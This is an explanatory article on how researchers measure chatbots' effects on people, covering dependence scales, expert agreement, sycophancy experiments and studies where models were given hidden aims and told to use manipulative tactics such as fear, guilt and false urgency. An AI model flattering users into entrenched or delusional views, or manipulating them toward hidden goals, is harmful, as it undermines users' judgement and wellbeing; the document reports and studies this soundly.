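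People can't say how much they need a chatbot before they have used it. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so their starting scores already include any effect of that week. The average scores were also so low that they had little room to fall, and they give almost no information about the few people who may be in trouble.

### Scales that measure something else

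Problematic use means compulsive use with harmful consequences. Hours of use are no better for identifying it than for identifying dependence. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role for the AI in managing emotions. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which intensely involved players did better than lonely players who played more casually.

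Researchers therefore ask about loss of control and harm, usually with questions borrowed from studies of other habits. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from research on social media, smartphones and computers, and one that included seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction. Such scales can detect a chatbot habit that resembles a gaming habit, but they may miss effects that are new to chatbots. Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can respond to a user's mood and tell them that they are right, and a questionnaire based on gambling won't cover whether someone now prefers a chatbot's company to that of friends.

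The questions often don't match the definition either. Six of the studies set out to examine psychological or emotional dependence, but only one used questions that fitted that aim. Four asked mainly about addictive behaviour, and the sixth used a mixed or unclear measure. Another eight studies did not define problematic use.

Dagnino and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Someone could agree with the last statement simply because ChatGPT is good at finding information. The total score therefore mixes loss of control, affection and convenience, so two people can get the same score for different reasons.

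Newer scales separate these things more clearly. Lakhan describes the Generative AI Dependency Scale, developed in six studies with 1,333 participants, which covers preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal. The AI Attachment Scale, from five studies with 1,259 people, has 15 items on emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. Lonelier people scored higher on replacing human contact but not on attachment overall, which is evidence that the scale measures more than loneliness. A single total would have hidden this difference.

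### Attachment and addiction

Psychologists use the words "attached" and "addicted" more strictly than people do when casually describing their own chatbot use. In attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure and is distressed by separation. The person also turns to the figure for comfort when upset (a safe haven) and gains the confidence to explore the world from the bond (a secure base). Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite conflict and harm.

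A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* applied these stricter definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). But the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

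In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is compatible with having a safe haven, but it doesn't show that the students were distressed without Replika or that Replika gave them the confidence to do more elsewhere.

The review is better evidence of the weakness of the existing studies than of whether attachment exists. It interprets the studies without pooling their results, and its selection wasn't exhaustive. The logs of the original database search had not survived, so each source was later checked against published records. The review also covers only work from 2010 to 2025, before some of the best-developed scales appeared.

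Other researchers more readily speak of addiction or attachment. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. The proposal is based on early clinical observations, which can justify investigating the idea but can't show how common or distinct the condition is. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026) reports that research by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, found that some people develop addictive patterns that affect their daily lives.

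Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* uses attachment theory to explain how chatbots create emotional bonds. Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from people who lost a companion. Lakhan describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of how users reacted after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and after the arrival of GPT-5 in August 2025 made some users' companions seem colder. The researchers analysed 54,861 online posts and surveyed 1,452 people. Users described feeling sad, losing a friend or partner, and trying to get the old companion back.

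These reactions fit two parts of attachment, the wish to stay close and distress at separation. According to Lakhan, evidence that chatbots serve as a secure base is still tentative, and grief over a valued relationship can be healthy. People who post about their loss are also probably more upset than those who don't.

Surveys of current users suggest the same thing. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey's researchers recruited participants from online groups for companion chatbots, where enthusiasts are likely to gather.

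Researchers have also looked for a pattern known from addiction, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. *When the market asks no price* reports that 23.4% of participants showed this pattern in experimental work by Kirk and colleagues. About a quarter of people would show it if each person's wanting and liking rose or fell at random, so the strength of this evidence depends on how large a change had to be to count.

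Some of the disagreement is about words. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines attachment to AI as a one-way emotional bond, which is far easier to demonstrate than all four functions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses "problematic" instead of the earlier label "pathological", and warns against reading its scores as a diagnosis or as an estimate of how common a disorder is.

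It is reasonable to believe that some people depend on chatbots, and that questionnaires partly capture this, without accepting that anyone has identified a new disorder. Lakhan wants researchers to measure separately the strength of the bond, the person's ability to pause or adjust their use, and the consequences for their life. Otherwise the argument can become circular. If missed work is part of the definition of dependence, then a finding that dependent people miss more work follows at least partly from the definition.

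### When experts disagree

A benchmark relies on someone other than the user to judge a conversation, unlike a questionnaire, so it matters whether qualified people agree. For four HumaneBench metrics that ImpactBench's outside panel reviewed, four or five experts rated each conversation. Pairs of experts gave the same answer between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the metric. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538.

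The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In the invented example below, two experts read ten conversations from a chatbot that often flatters users and ten from one that rarely does. For each conversation, they decide whether the chatbot flattered the user.

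| | Frequent flattery | Rare flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts say yes | 4 | 0 |
| Both experts say no | 4 | 8 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 52.6% | 18.9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

The disagreement expected by chance is how often two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ. With ten yeses and ten noes, they would differ 52.6% of the time. The experts disagreed in only 20% of cases, so alpha is 1 − (20 ÷ 52.6), or 0.62. With two yeses and 18 noes, two random answers would differ only 18.9% of the time, so the same 20% disagreement would be slightly worse than chance.

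Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set both thresholds in advance as a condition for calling its AI judges adequate. Its experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49 on two kinds of judgement, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the AI judges were adequate. ImpactBench's best result, 0.538, is also below both thresholds.

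Low agreement means that one expert's verdict can't substitute for another's. It also weakens comparisons between the judge model and the experts, since a majority verdict may come from a divided panel. But it doesn't show that the behaviour is imaginary or impossible to measure. The experts rated only nine conversations per metric, and the definition may have been vague or the conversations poor tests of the behaviour. According to MIT Media Lab, the experts considered the examples adequate in just 60.6% of assessments, and the team used the results to refine disputed constructs.

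Averaging several ratings can improve reliability. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single rater was 0.571, but the reliability of the panel's average was 0.802. *AUV-Bench* (2026), which asked professionals to rate the look of user interfaces, found alphas between 0.328 and 0.431, while averages of three ratings had reliabilities between 0.596 and 0.694. Averaging works because random errors partly cancel out, but it can't settle a disagreement about meaning. If half the experts think that supporting a learner means holding back the answer and half think it means explaining the answer well, their average represents neither view.

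High agreement among judge models can also be misleading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer scoring instructions made five judge models agree more with one another but no more with humans.

### Autonomy, and the case for a rough measure

Autonomy is harder to define than flattery. Several of ImpactBench's source benchmarks concern it, and the same ten models score differently across them. On positive metrics, the models passed 72.7% of conversations in HumanAgency Bench, 56.4% in a benchmark of cognitive autonomy and 47.1% in one about giving information without taking over the decision. Each benchmark tests different behaviours, so these results don't contradict each other. But anyone who reported one of them as "the autonomy score" could make the models look good or bad by choosing the benchmark.

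Researchers can also ask users whether they feel free to make their own choices. In one study that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, students who felt their needs for autonomy, competence and connection were frustrated tended to rely more on AI. Self-reports are especially unreliable here because a person can feel free while being steered. Someone whose chatbot mentions only two of five possible careers may sincerely report choosing between them without pressure.

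*The measurement problem we can't ignore*, by Erika, who leads Building Humane Technology, describes how participants struggled with such questions at the MIT workshop that led to ImpactBench. Validation from a chatbot may help someone who is grieving but harm someone with anxious misperceptions about their relationships, so the same reply could deserve opposite scores. Erika writes that "care resists measurement" and that benchmarks can't show actual human impact. She still wants them because they help developers notice patterns and ask better questions. She quotes the systems thinker Donella Meadows, who held that nobody can define or measure justice or love, but that they will disappear if nobody speaks up for them or designs systems to produce them.

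The practical argument for a rough measure of autonomy is that developers will optimize for something anyway. Without one, they still have figures for user satisfaction and time spent in the app, and either can rise while a chatbot makes more of its users' decisions.

The argument against measuring a value is that people can end up pursuing the number instead. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to score well on a metric for inviting users to reason. The chatbot might learn to add "What do you think?" to every answer. Users would skip the question, but the chatbot's autonomy score would rise, and the company could advertise that it respects users' independence.

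Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of the metric. A metric that detects when a chatbot writes a student's essay is useful for finding and fixing that behaviour. It becomes misleading when its developers call it a measure of autonomy, because autonomy involves much more than the test measures. Naming the metric after the behaviour would partly solve this problem, although a company could still train its model to pass the test.

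### Loss of skill

Loss of skill is easier to define. It means someone performs worse without AI than they would have if they hadn't been using it. Researchers can measure it by giving people a task without AI and comparing them with a group that practised unaided. Dagnino and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had worked with AI did markedly worse at problem-solving and coding when it became unavailable. But they note that studies of actual skills have had contrasting results.

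The main weakness of such a test is that a sudden drop in performance may be temporary. A driver who has used satellite navigation for years may get lost on the first day without it but manage well a week later. Repeating the test after a few weeks without AI would help distinguish a disrupted routine from a real decline in skill.

Most researchers in this field have used surveys rather than tests, but people aren't necessarily good judges of their own abilities. In one study, participants who reported more critical thinking also scored higher on overreliance. Perhaps confident people delegate more, or perhaps these participants overrated their critical thinking. Unlike a survey, a test of critical thinking could distinguish between these explanations.

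Even a real loss of skill may not matter much. Dagnino and colleagues compare some AI use to long-accepted reliance on calculators and search engines, and warn against treating all delegation as a disorder. Losing a skill is a harm only if the person will need it when the tool fails or to notice the tool's mistakes.

### Other languages and whole societies

Scores from one country may not mean the same thing in another. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 17 came from China and 20 studied college or university students. Their findings on academic stress, for example, may not apply to pensioners in Portugal.

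In a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, at least a third reported one or more behaviours related to attachment, and 20.94% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets, according to the online magazine Silicon Canals. Some respondents missed their chatbot after time away, while others used polite social language with it. But saying "please" to a chatbot may be a sign of warmth in one country and habit in another, so a difference between two national averages wouldn't necessarily be a difference in attachment.

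Translating an attachment questionnaire isn't enough to make its scores comparable between countries. Researchers test for measurement equivalence by checking whether people in two countries who have the same overall level of attachment answer each question similarly. If German and Chinese respondents with equal overall scores answer a question about friendship very differently, that question is measuring something besides attachment.

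Slow change across a society is the hardest kind of influence to measure. Researchers usually use surveys, but a single survey describes only one moment. They would need to ask the same questions for years, ideally starting before chatbots became common. Even then, they would have no society without AI to compare with, so it would be hard to separate AI's effects from those of changes in prices, politics and other technologies over the same years.

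A randomized trial that compares AI users with non-users could underestimate AI's total effect, because people who don't use AI can be affected by those who do. If a man's friends start taking their problems to a chatbot instead of phoning him, he may become lonelier without ever having used one, but the trial would count him as unaffected. Schools or towns that adopt AI at different times allow a rough comparison, but the early adopters may be richer or may already have been changing faster than the rest.

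## Whether scores of model behaviour predict effects on people

Scoring a model's behaviour is cheaper than running a trial, but researchers disagree about how much such a score reveals about effects on users.

One side holds that behaviours such as flattery are worth scoring because they plausibly cause harm. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a man that his neighbours are spying on him, most people would worry without needing evidence from a clinical trial. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulation in which a sycophantic chatbot could lead even perfectly rational simulated users into delusion. Users who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy fell into delusion much less often, but sycophancy still raised their risk. A simulation can show that harm is possible under its assumptions, but not how often it happens to real people.

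Developers can also change a model's behaviour directly. The Center for Humane Technology notes that AI companies compete to climb capability rankings. It hopes for similar competition over how well models support critical thinking or respond to a user in crisis.

The other side objects that a proxy without a proven link to harm may direct effort to whatever is easy to observe. The Center for Humane Technology, which considers the link real but indirect, illustrates this with the old joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them elsewhere. Suppose chatbots harm lonely users mainly by being available all night, and pet names make no difference. Developers could then improve their ImpactBench scores by removing pet names without helping anyone.

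Some behaviour may be worth scoring whatever its effects. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by trying to bypass someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. On this view, a chatbot that tries to frighten someone into buying a supplement wrongs them even if they don't buy it. A count of such attempts can therefore measure process harm without predicting outcomes. It would have to predict them only if someone used it to estimate how many people the chatbot influenced.

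### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. It can take years to find out whether a treatment reduces deaths, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

A treatment can improve a marker without helping patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients given one of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients given a placebo.

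A correlation between marker and outcome is therefore not enough. Treatments that improve a valid surrogate must also help patients, and those that improve it more must help them more. Researchers can check this by collecting many trials, each of which gives one effect on the marker and one on the outcome, and fitting a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on marker

The marker is useful if b is clearly different from zero and the trials lie close to the line. If a is not zero, treatments also affect patients in ways that the marker misses.

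The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989, under which the marker must account for the treatment's whole effect. Once researchers know a patient's marker level, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

For chatbots, the treatment is a change of model, the marker is the behaviour score, and the outcome is what happens to users. Researchers would have to show that users do better when a developer improves the score. They would have to show this separately for each outcome, since a sycophancy score that predicts how people handle a quarrel may not predict their politics or their loneliness.

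### Sycophancy in a spoken conversation about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between sycophancy and opinion change in spoken conversations. They asked 616 UK adults to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (had not gone far enough) to 10 (had gone too far). Most then spoke with GPT-4o, for about ten minutes on average, and answered again. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

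The researchers randomly assigned the model the stance that feminism had gone too far, the stance that it had not gone far enough, or no stance. They told the model to keep its stance "if tenable" but did not instruct it to persuade.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled each transcript as sycophantic or not. Signs of sycophancy included heavy praise, challenges that the model softened or dropped, and frequent changes of subject when the participant made a difficult argument. A conversation could count as sycophantic even if the model disagreed with the participant.

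The table gives the shift in opinion compared with the control group, for someone who started at the midpoint. A minus sign means a shift towards "not far enough".

| Model's stance | Conversations | Labelled sycophantic | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 164 | 98.2% | −0.37 |
| Not far enough | 151 | 87.4% | −0.96 |
| Too far | 137 | 86.9% | +0.38 |

The conversations changed opinions, but sycophancy was not associated with the change. Frantzi and colleagues estimated a difference of −0.05 points between sycophantic and other conversations, after accounting for the model's stance and the participant's first answer. Participants in sycophantic conversations still rated the AI 1.7 points more persuasive on a scale from 0 to 10. They also felt better about the conversation, by 1.9 points, and rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs.

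These are associations, not causal estimates, because the researchers randomly assigned the stance but not the sycophancy. The model's behaviour depended partly on what the participant said. A friendly participant may have drawn more praise from the model and might have rated any conversation as persuasive. In that case, friendliness would explain both the sycophancy and the rating. The lack of a link with opinion change could also be misleading. If the model flattered mainly people who were hard to persuade, flattery might have changed minds without the comparison showing it.

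The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were labelled not sycophantic. By a standard approximation, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.54 to 0.44 points. That range includes effects as large as the shift produced by the model with no assigned stance. Some of the 40 labels may be wrong, too. In a check on 19 transcripts, Gemini labelled two as not sycophantic. One human coder agreed about one of them, and the other coder agreed about neither.

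An average can also hide sycophancy's most obvious effect. If flattery strengthened everyone's existing view, it would move some people up the scale and others down, and the average change could be close to zero. Frantzi and colleagues therefore checked whether the association varied with people's first opinions. They found no significant difference, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of moderation.

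### Experiments that varied sycophancy

Researchers can estimate how sycophancy affects people by varying it deliberately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with 2,405 US participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged that the poster was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

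Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how sycophancy affected these ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
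| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but all six were statistically significant. The sycophantic model in the live chat endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so its behaviour was not exaggerated. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to either outcome.

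A possible explanation appears in an early version of the paper that Cheng and colleagues released in 2025. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

This is good evidence that sycophancy can affect people, but the experiments measured judgements and intentions, and someone who tells researchers they won't apologize may still do so later. The experiments also compared two kinds of advice without including a group that got none, so they can't show whether sycophantic advice is worse than no advice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) also compared two chatbots, with novices solving problems, and found that the less sycophantic one corrected more of their mistaken beliefs.

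*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without advice. About 1,500 US participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, depending on random assignment, they had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

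The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart in their decisions. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, while the more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

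Extra sycophancy therefore had a real effect, as people who want to score it would expect. But judging the ordinary chatbot by a high sycophancy score alone would have been misleading, because its users moved away from their first leaning and became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen. In the line used for surrogate endpoints, b has the expected sign but a is not zero, because a chatbot's advice also contains useful information that the sycophancy score doesn't measure.

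The kind of sycophancy also matters. The share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on decisions better than its agreeableness did. Flattery was the weakest predictor, so a benchmark that counts compliments could be measuring the least important part of sycophancy. These differences may help explain the result on feminism, where the sycophancy label depended heavily on how the model talked.

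People's ratings could measure a chatbot's sycophancy very reliably, since people readily notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings were 2.32 standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for less sycophantic ones. This shows that the ratings track sycophancy, but not that they predict its effects on people.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

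The evidence on manipulation gives less support for using behaviour scores to predict effects on people. In a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy. They also told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in another. They then used a judge model to check for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency.

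The researchers counted tactics only in the conversations about public policy. In those, 30.3% of replies contained at least one tactic when the model was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, agreed to sign a petition or offered money. A developer who compared the versions by their tactics would have expected a large difference in influence.

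Tactics may still have some effect. The instructions to manipulate probably changed other things besides the number of tactics. For example, replies that try to frighten people may have less room for good arguments. In finance and health, the version with these instructions had a larger effect on some measures of belief.

A single total of different tactics is also a poor predictor of belief change if some tactics increase it and others reduce it. Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

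The Puppet project, from MIT and Carnegie Mellon, tested whether existing manipulation detectors predict changes in belief. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as encouraging risky investments, or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

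The researchers then applied nine scores from four earlier projects to the conversations. Eight had almost no correlation with how much beliefs changed (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached 0.14. Shen and colleagues stress that the detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is their purpose.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each participant's final rating. The changes they predicted correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But these models also had the first rating, which helps prediction on its own because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, not much better than the roughly 22 points from always guessing the average change. The models also used complete conversations with real people, which a developer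 doesn't have before release.

Using facts made models more persuasive in the *Levers* trial, and may predict influence better than manipulative tactics do. A developer who looked only for threats and guilt trips would miss this source of influence. But the number of facts would be a poor measure of harm, because an honest, well-informed tutor would get one of the worst scores.

### The study that would settle the matter

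These experiments involved very few models. Puppet and the feminism experiment relied mainly on GPT-4o, and Google DeepMind tested one model with two sets of instructions. A developer needs to know whether a model with a better score will also have better effects on its users, and each model provides only one observation for answering that question, however many people talk to it.

A decisive study might first score 40 models on the same benchmark. Researchers would then randomly assign people to use one of the models or none, without revealing which model they had. They would measure outcomes that the benchmark is supposed to predict, such as whether people had apologized after a quarrel or still held a false belief a month later, and then test whether the scores predicted each model's average effect.

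A study needs many models to estimate the correlation between scores and effects precisely. If the correlation were 0.6 across ten models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so there might be no link. With 40 models, it would run from about 0.35 to 0.77. Testing 40 models with 500 people each would take 20,000 participants plus a control group. This is much smaller than the *Levers* trial, but detecting small differences between models would take more people.

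Comparing different companies' models would not be enough, because they differ in many ways. A less sycophantic model may also be better informed, and its users may benefit from the information. Its sycophancy score would then predict better outcomes, but reducing sycophancy in another model might not help anybody. Assuming that it would help is the same mistake that was made with the heart drugs. Some of the 40 models should therefore be versions of the same model that differ, as far as possible, in only one behaviour.

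Conlon and Schwardmann did part of this work by scoring their chatbots' replies to 60 standard opening messages, much as in a benchmark, and comparing the scores with the effects on participants in each kind of decision. When the share of supporting arguments was 10 percentage points higher, the chatbot narrowed the gap between participants by about 0.07 standard deviations less. The researchers then sent the same messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

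But no participants talked to those 102 models. The link between scores and effects was found by comparing decisions, using two models and two sets of instructions, and it may not hold between models. Randomly assigning people to 40 of the models would test whether it does.

The results would also have to apply to models that don't exist yet. GPT-4o had already been replaced by the time Frantzi and colleagues reported their findings on it. Researchers could use the scores to predict the effects of several newly released models, then run a smaller trial to check the predictions.

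## Whether a metric needs published evidence before it is used

Nobody yet knows how well most behaviour scores predict effects on people, and finding out could take trials with dozens of models. In the meantime, developers, researchers and lawmakers have to decide which metrics to use. They could require published evidence for each metric, accept expert knowledge as a substitute, or try any clearly defined metric and drop it if it fails.

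### The case for each rule

The main reason to demand evidence first is that developers can change their products as soon as they start to care about a score. ImpactBench labels each behaviour as good or bad, and if a label is wrong, companies could improve their scores by making their chatbots worse. For example, if warm replies help isolated users get through a bad week but a metric penalizes warmth, developers may make their chatbots less warm to raise their scores, and those users would lose that help.

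But a separate trial for every metric would be extremely expensive. In a trial with two equal groups, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting an effect need roughly:

people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

A single chatbot habit, such as using pet names, probably has a small effect on users. If the effect is 0.1 standard deviations, a trial to detect it needs 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 in all. Running a separate trial of that size for each of ImpactBench's 809 metrics would take about 2.6 million participants. Researchers could reduce this number by varying several behaviours in one trial, but some trials would be unethical at any size, such as one that assigned suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

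For such harms, expert knowledge may be the best guide available. A psychiatrist doesn't need a study of chatbots to know that confirming a patient's delusion is dangerous. People also respond to chatbots in some of the ways they respond to each other, so decades of research on flattery, loneliness and attachment could be useful from the start. But experts can be wrong about a new technology. Most of the researchers in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey wrongly predicted how an ordinary chatbot would affect people's decisions.

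The argument for trying any clearly defined metric is that nobody can collect evidence about a metric until someone runs it. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that this evidence has to accumulate because validity can't be reduced to a single statistic. Some of that evidence comes from comparing metrics already in use. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for discriminant validity and its counterpart, convergent validity (whether tests of similar things agree).

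In a related analysis, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared how individual benchmarks ranked the ten models with how the rest of ImpactBench ranked them. On positive metrics, the median correlation was 0.73, but the financial benchmark's was −0.57, so models that did well elsewhere tended to do badly on it. The financial metrics may be faulty, or good financial help may require something that the other benchmarks don't measure. Researchers can't tell from the correlation alone whether to drop the benchmark.

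A rule for removing failed metrics therefore works only if somebody decides in advance what counts as failure. Metrics can also pass by chance. If researchers tested all 809 against an outcome such as loneliness, about 40 would reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if none were related to that outcome.

The field also has few agreed practices for retiring benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) describes a framework of 46 quality criteria that researchers applied to 24 benchmarks. They found large differences in quality, even among those that developers and policymakers widely use. The framework covers a benchmark's whole life, but it offers only suggestions for retirement because nobody can score the retirement of a benchmark that is still active.

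### What ImpactBench requires

MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission*, the open call for ImpactBench, told contributors to define what they wanted to measure, point to any literature on it and explain how it related to constructs already in the project. Contributors also had to cite empirical evidence that it was relevant to human flourishing. This evidence could come from studies of language models or from other research showing that people respond systematically to the behaviour being measured.

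The released version is looser because the justification may now rest on "empirical evidence or established domain knowledge", according to MIT Media Lab. The paper by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues contains both wordings, so it isn't clear how strictly the team applied either. The invented proposals below illustrate the difference.

| Proposed metric and its support | Open call | Released version |
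|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with false beliefs, supported by a trial with a chatbot | Admits | Admits |
| Using guilt to stop a user leaving, supported by studies of couples | Admits | Admits |
| Mishandling grief after a miscarriage, supported by midwives' experience but no studies | Excludes | Admits |
| Using too many exclamation marks, supported by one person's dislike of them | Excludes | Excludes |

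The looser wording allows metrics for problems that practitioners notice before researchers study them, but it leaves some cases unclear. MIT Media Lab invites people with lived experience to propose metrics, but a father who saw his daughter withdraw from her friends because of a chatbot may have neither a study to cite nor established domain knowledge.

Under either wording, the justification supports a whole benchmark, not each metric in it. The benchmark on emotional dependence has 15 metrics, covering behaviours as different as expressing love and soliciting secrets. A good study of emotional dependence would justify measuring dependence without showing that each of these behaviours contributes to it.

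MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* took many of its metrics from existing benchmarks and not from its open call. The team checked these metrics against their sources, but a metric can match its source even if the source had little evidence for it. Requiring only a clear definition would exclude very little, because language models can now write definitions easily. The project's own software can generate metrics from a benchmark's name and description.

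ImpactBench keeps testing metrics after it admits them. The team says it can refine or retire them as evidence changes, although contributors can't withdraw what they have submitted. Several definitions are still under review, but the scores are already public. The website gives each metric's validation status. It also offers a one-page "AI Nutrition Label" that grades a model so that, for example, a parent can compare two chatbots. A parent who looks only at the grades won't learn how well tested the underlying metrics are.

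### The argument from social media

The Center for Humane Technology argues that society has already been harmed by measuring the effects of social media too late. People warned more than a decade ago that the platforms might cause depression and body image problems and weaken the public's shared sense of reality. By the time the evidence was strong enough to act on, the Center says, the platforms were enormous and the harms entrenched. It expects there to be less time to act on AI, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Courts, regulators, parents and teachers are already asking for evidence.

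This is an argument for starting research sooner, and the Center doesn't recommend lower standards. It fears repeating mistakes such as measuring the wrong things and confusing correlation with causation. It also wants researchers to share methods and check each other's results, since a single study can't establish that a measure is valid.

Some psychologists dispute the history behind the comparison. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Candice Odgers, reviewing Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature* in 2024, argued that science did not support the book's suggestion that digital technologies were causing an epidemic of mental illness among young people.

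If these critics are right, an early metric of teenagers' screen time would have led companies and lawmakers to focus on a minor cause of unhappiness. Their evidence doesn't prove that social media was harmless, because a small average association can hide serious harm to a few people. Researchers have also argued about this for more than ten years, which supports the Center's point that waiting for agreement can take too long.

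Acting on a weak metric can also do harm. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that benchmarks with poor validity can misdirect research and lead to policies that lack sound evidence.

A weak metric could mislead a jury. The ten models failed ImpactBench's metric for pet names in 86.7% of conversations. A lawyer could present that figure as evidence that chatbots usually make people dependent, although it describes only how models behaved in stress tests. The concern is realistic because MIT Media Lab offered to run contributors' benchmarks on transcripts from court cases and says it works with attorneys, regulators and policymakers. It also reports that its earlier research on companion chatbots was cited as a key inspiration for a California law, Senate Bill 243.

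The Center's argument is strongest for collecting scores early, and the warnings about weak metrics apply mainly to acting on those scores. A company that starts recording an unproven metric today will have a baseline if the metric later turns out to matter. If it doesn't, the company has wasted some computing time. The effects of a public ranking are harder to undo, because customers may already have chosen products based on it and developers may already have changed theirs.

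### How much evidence benchmarks usually have

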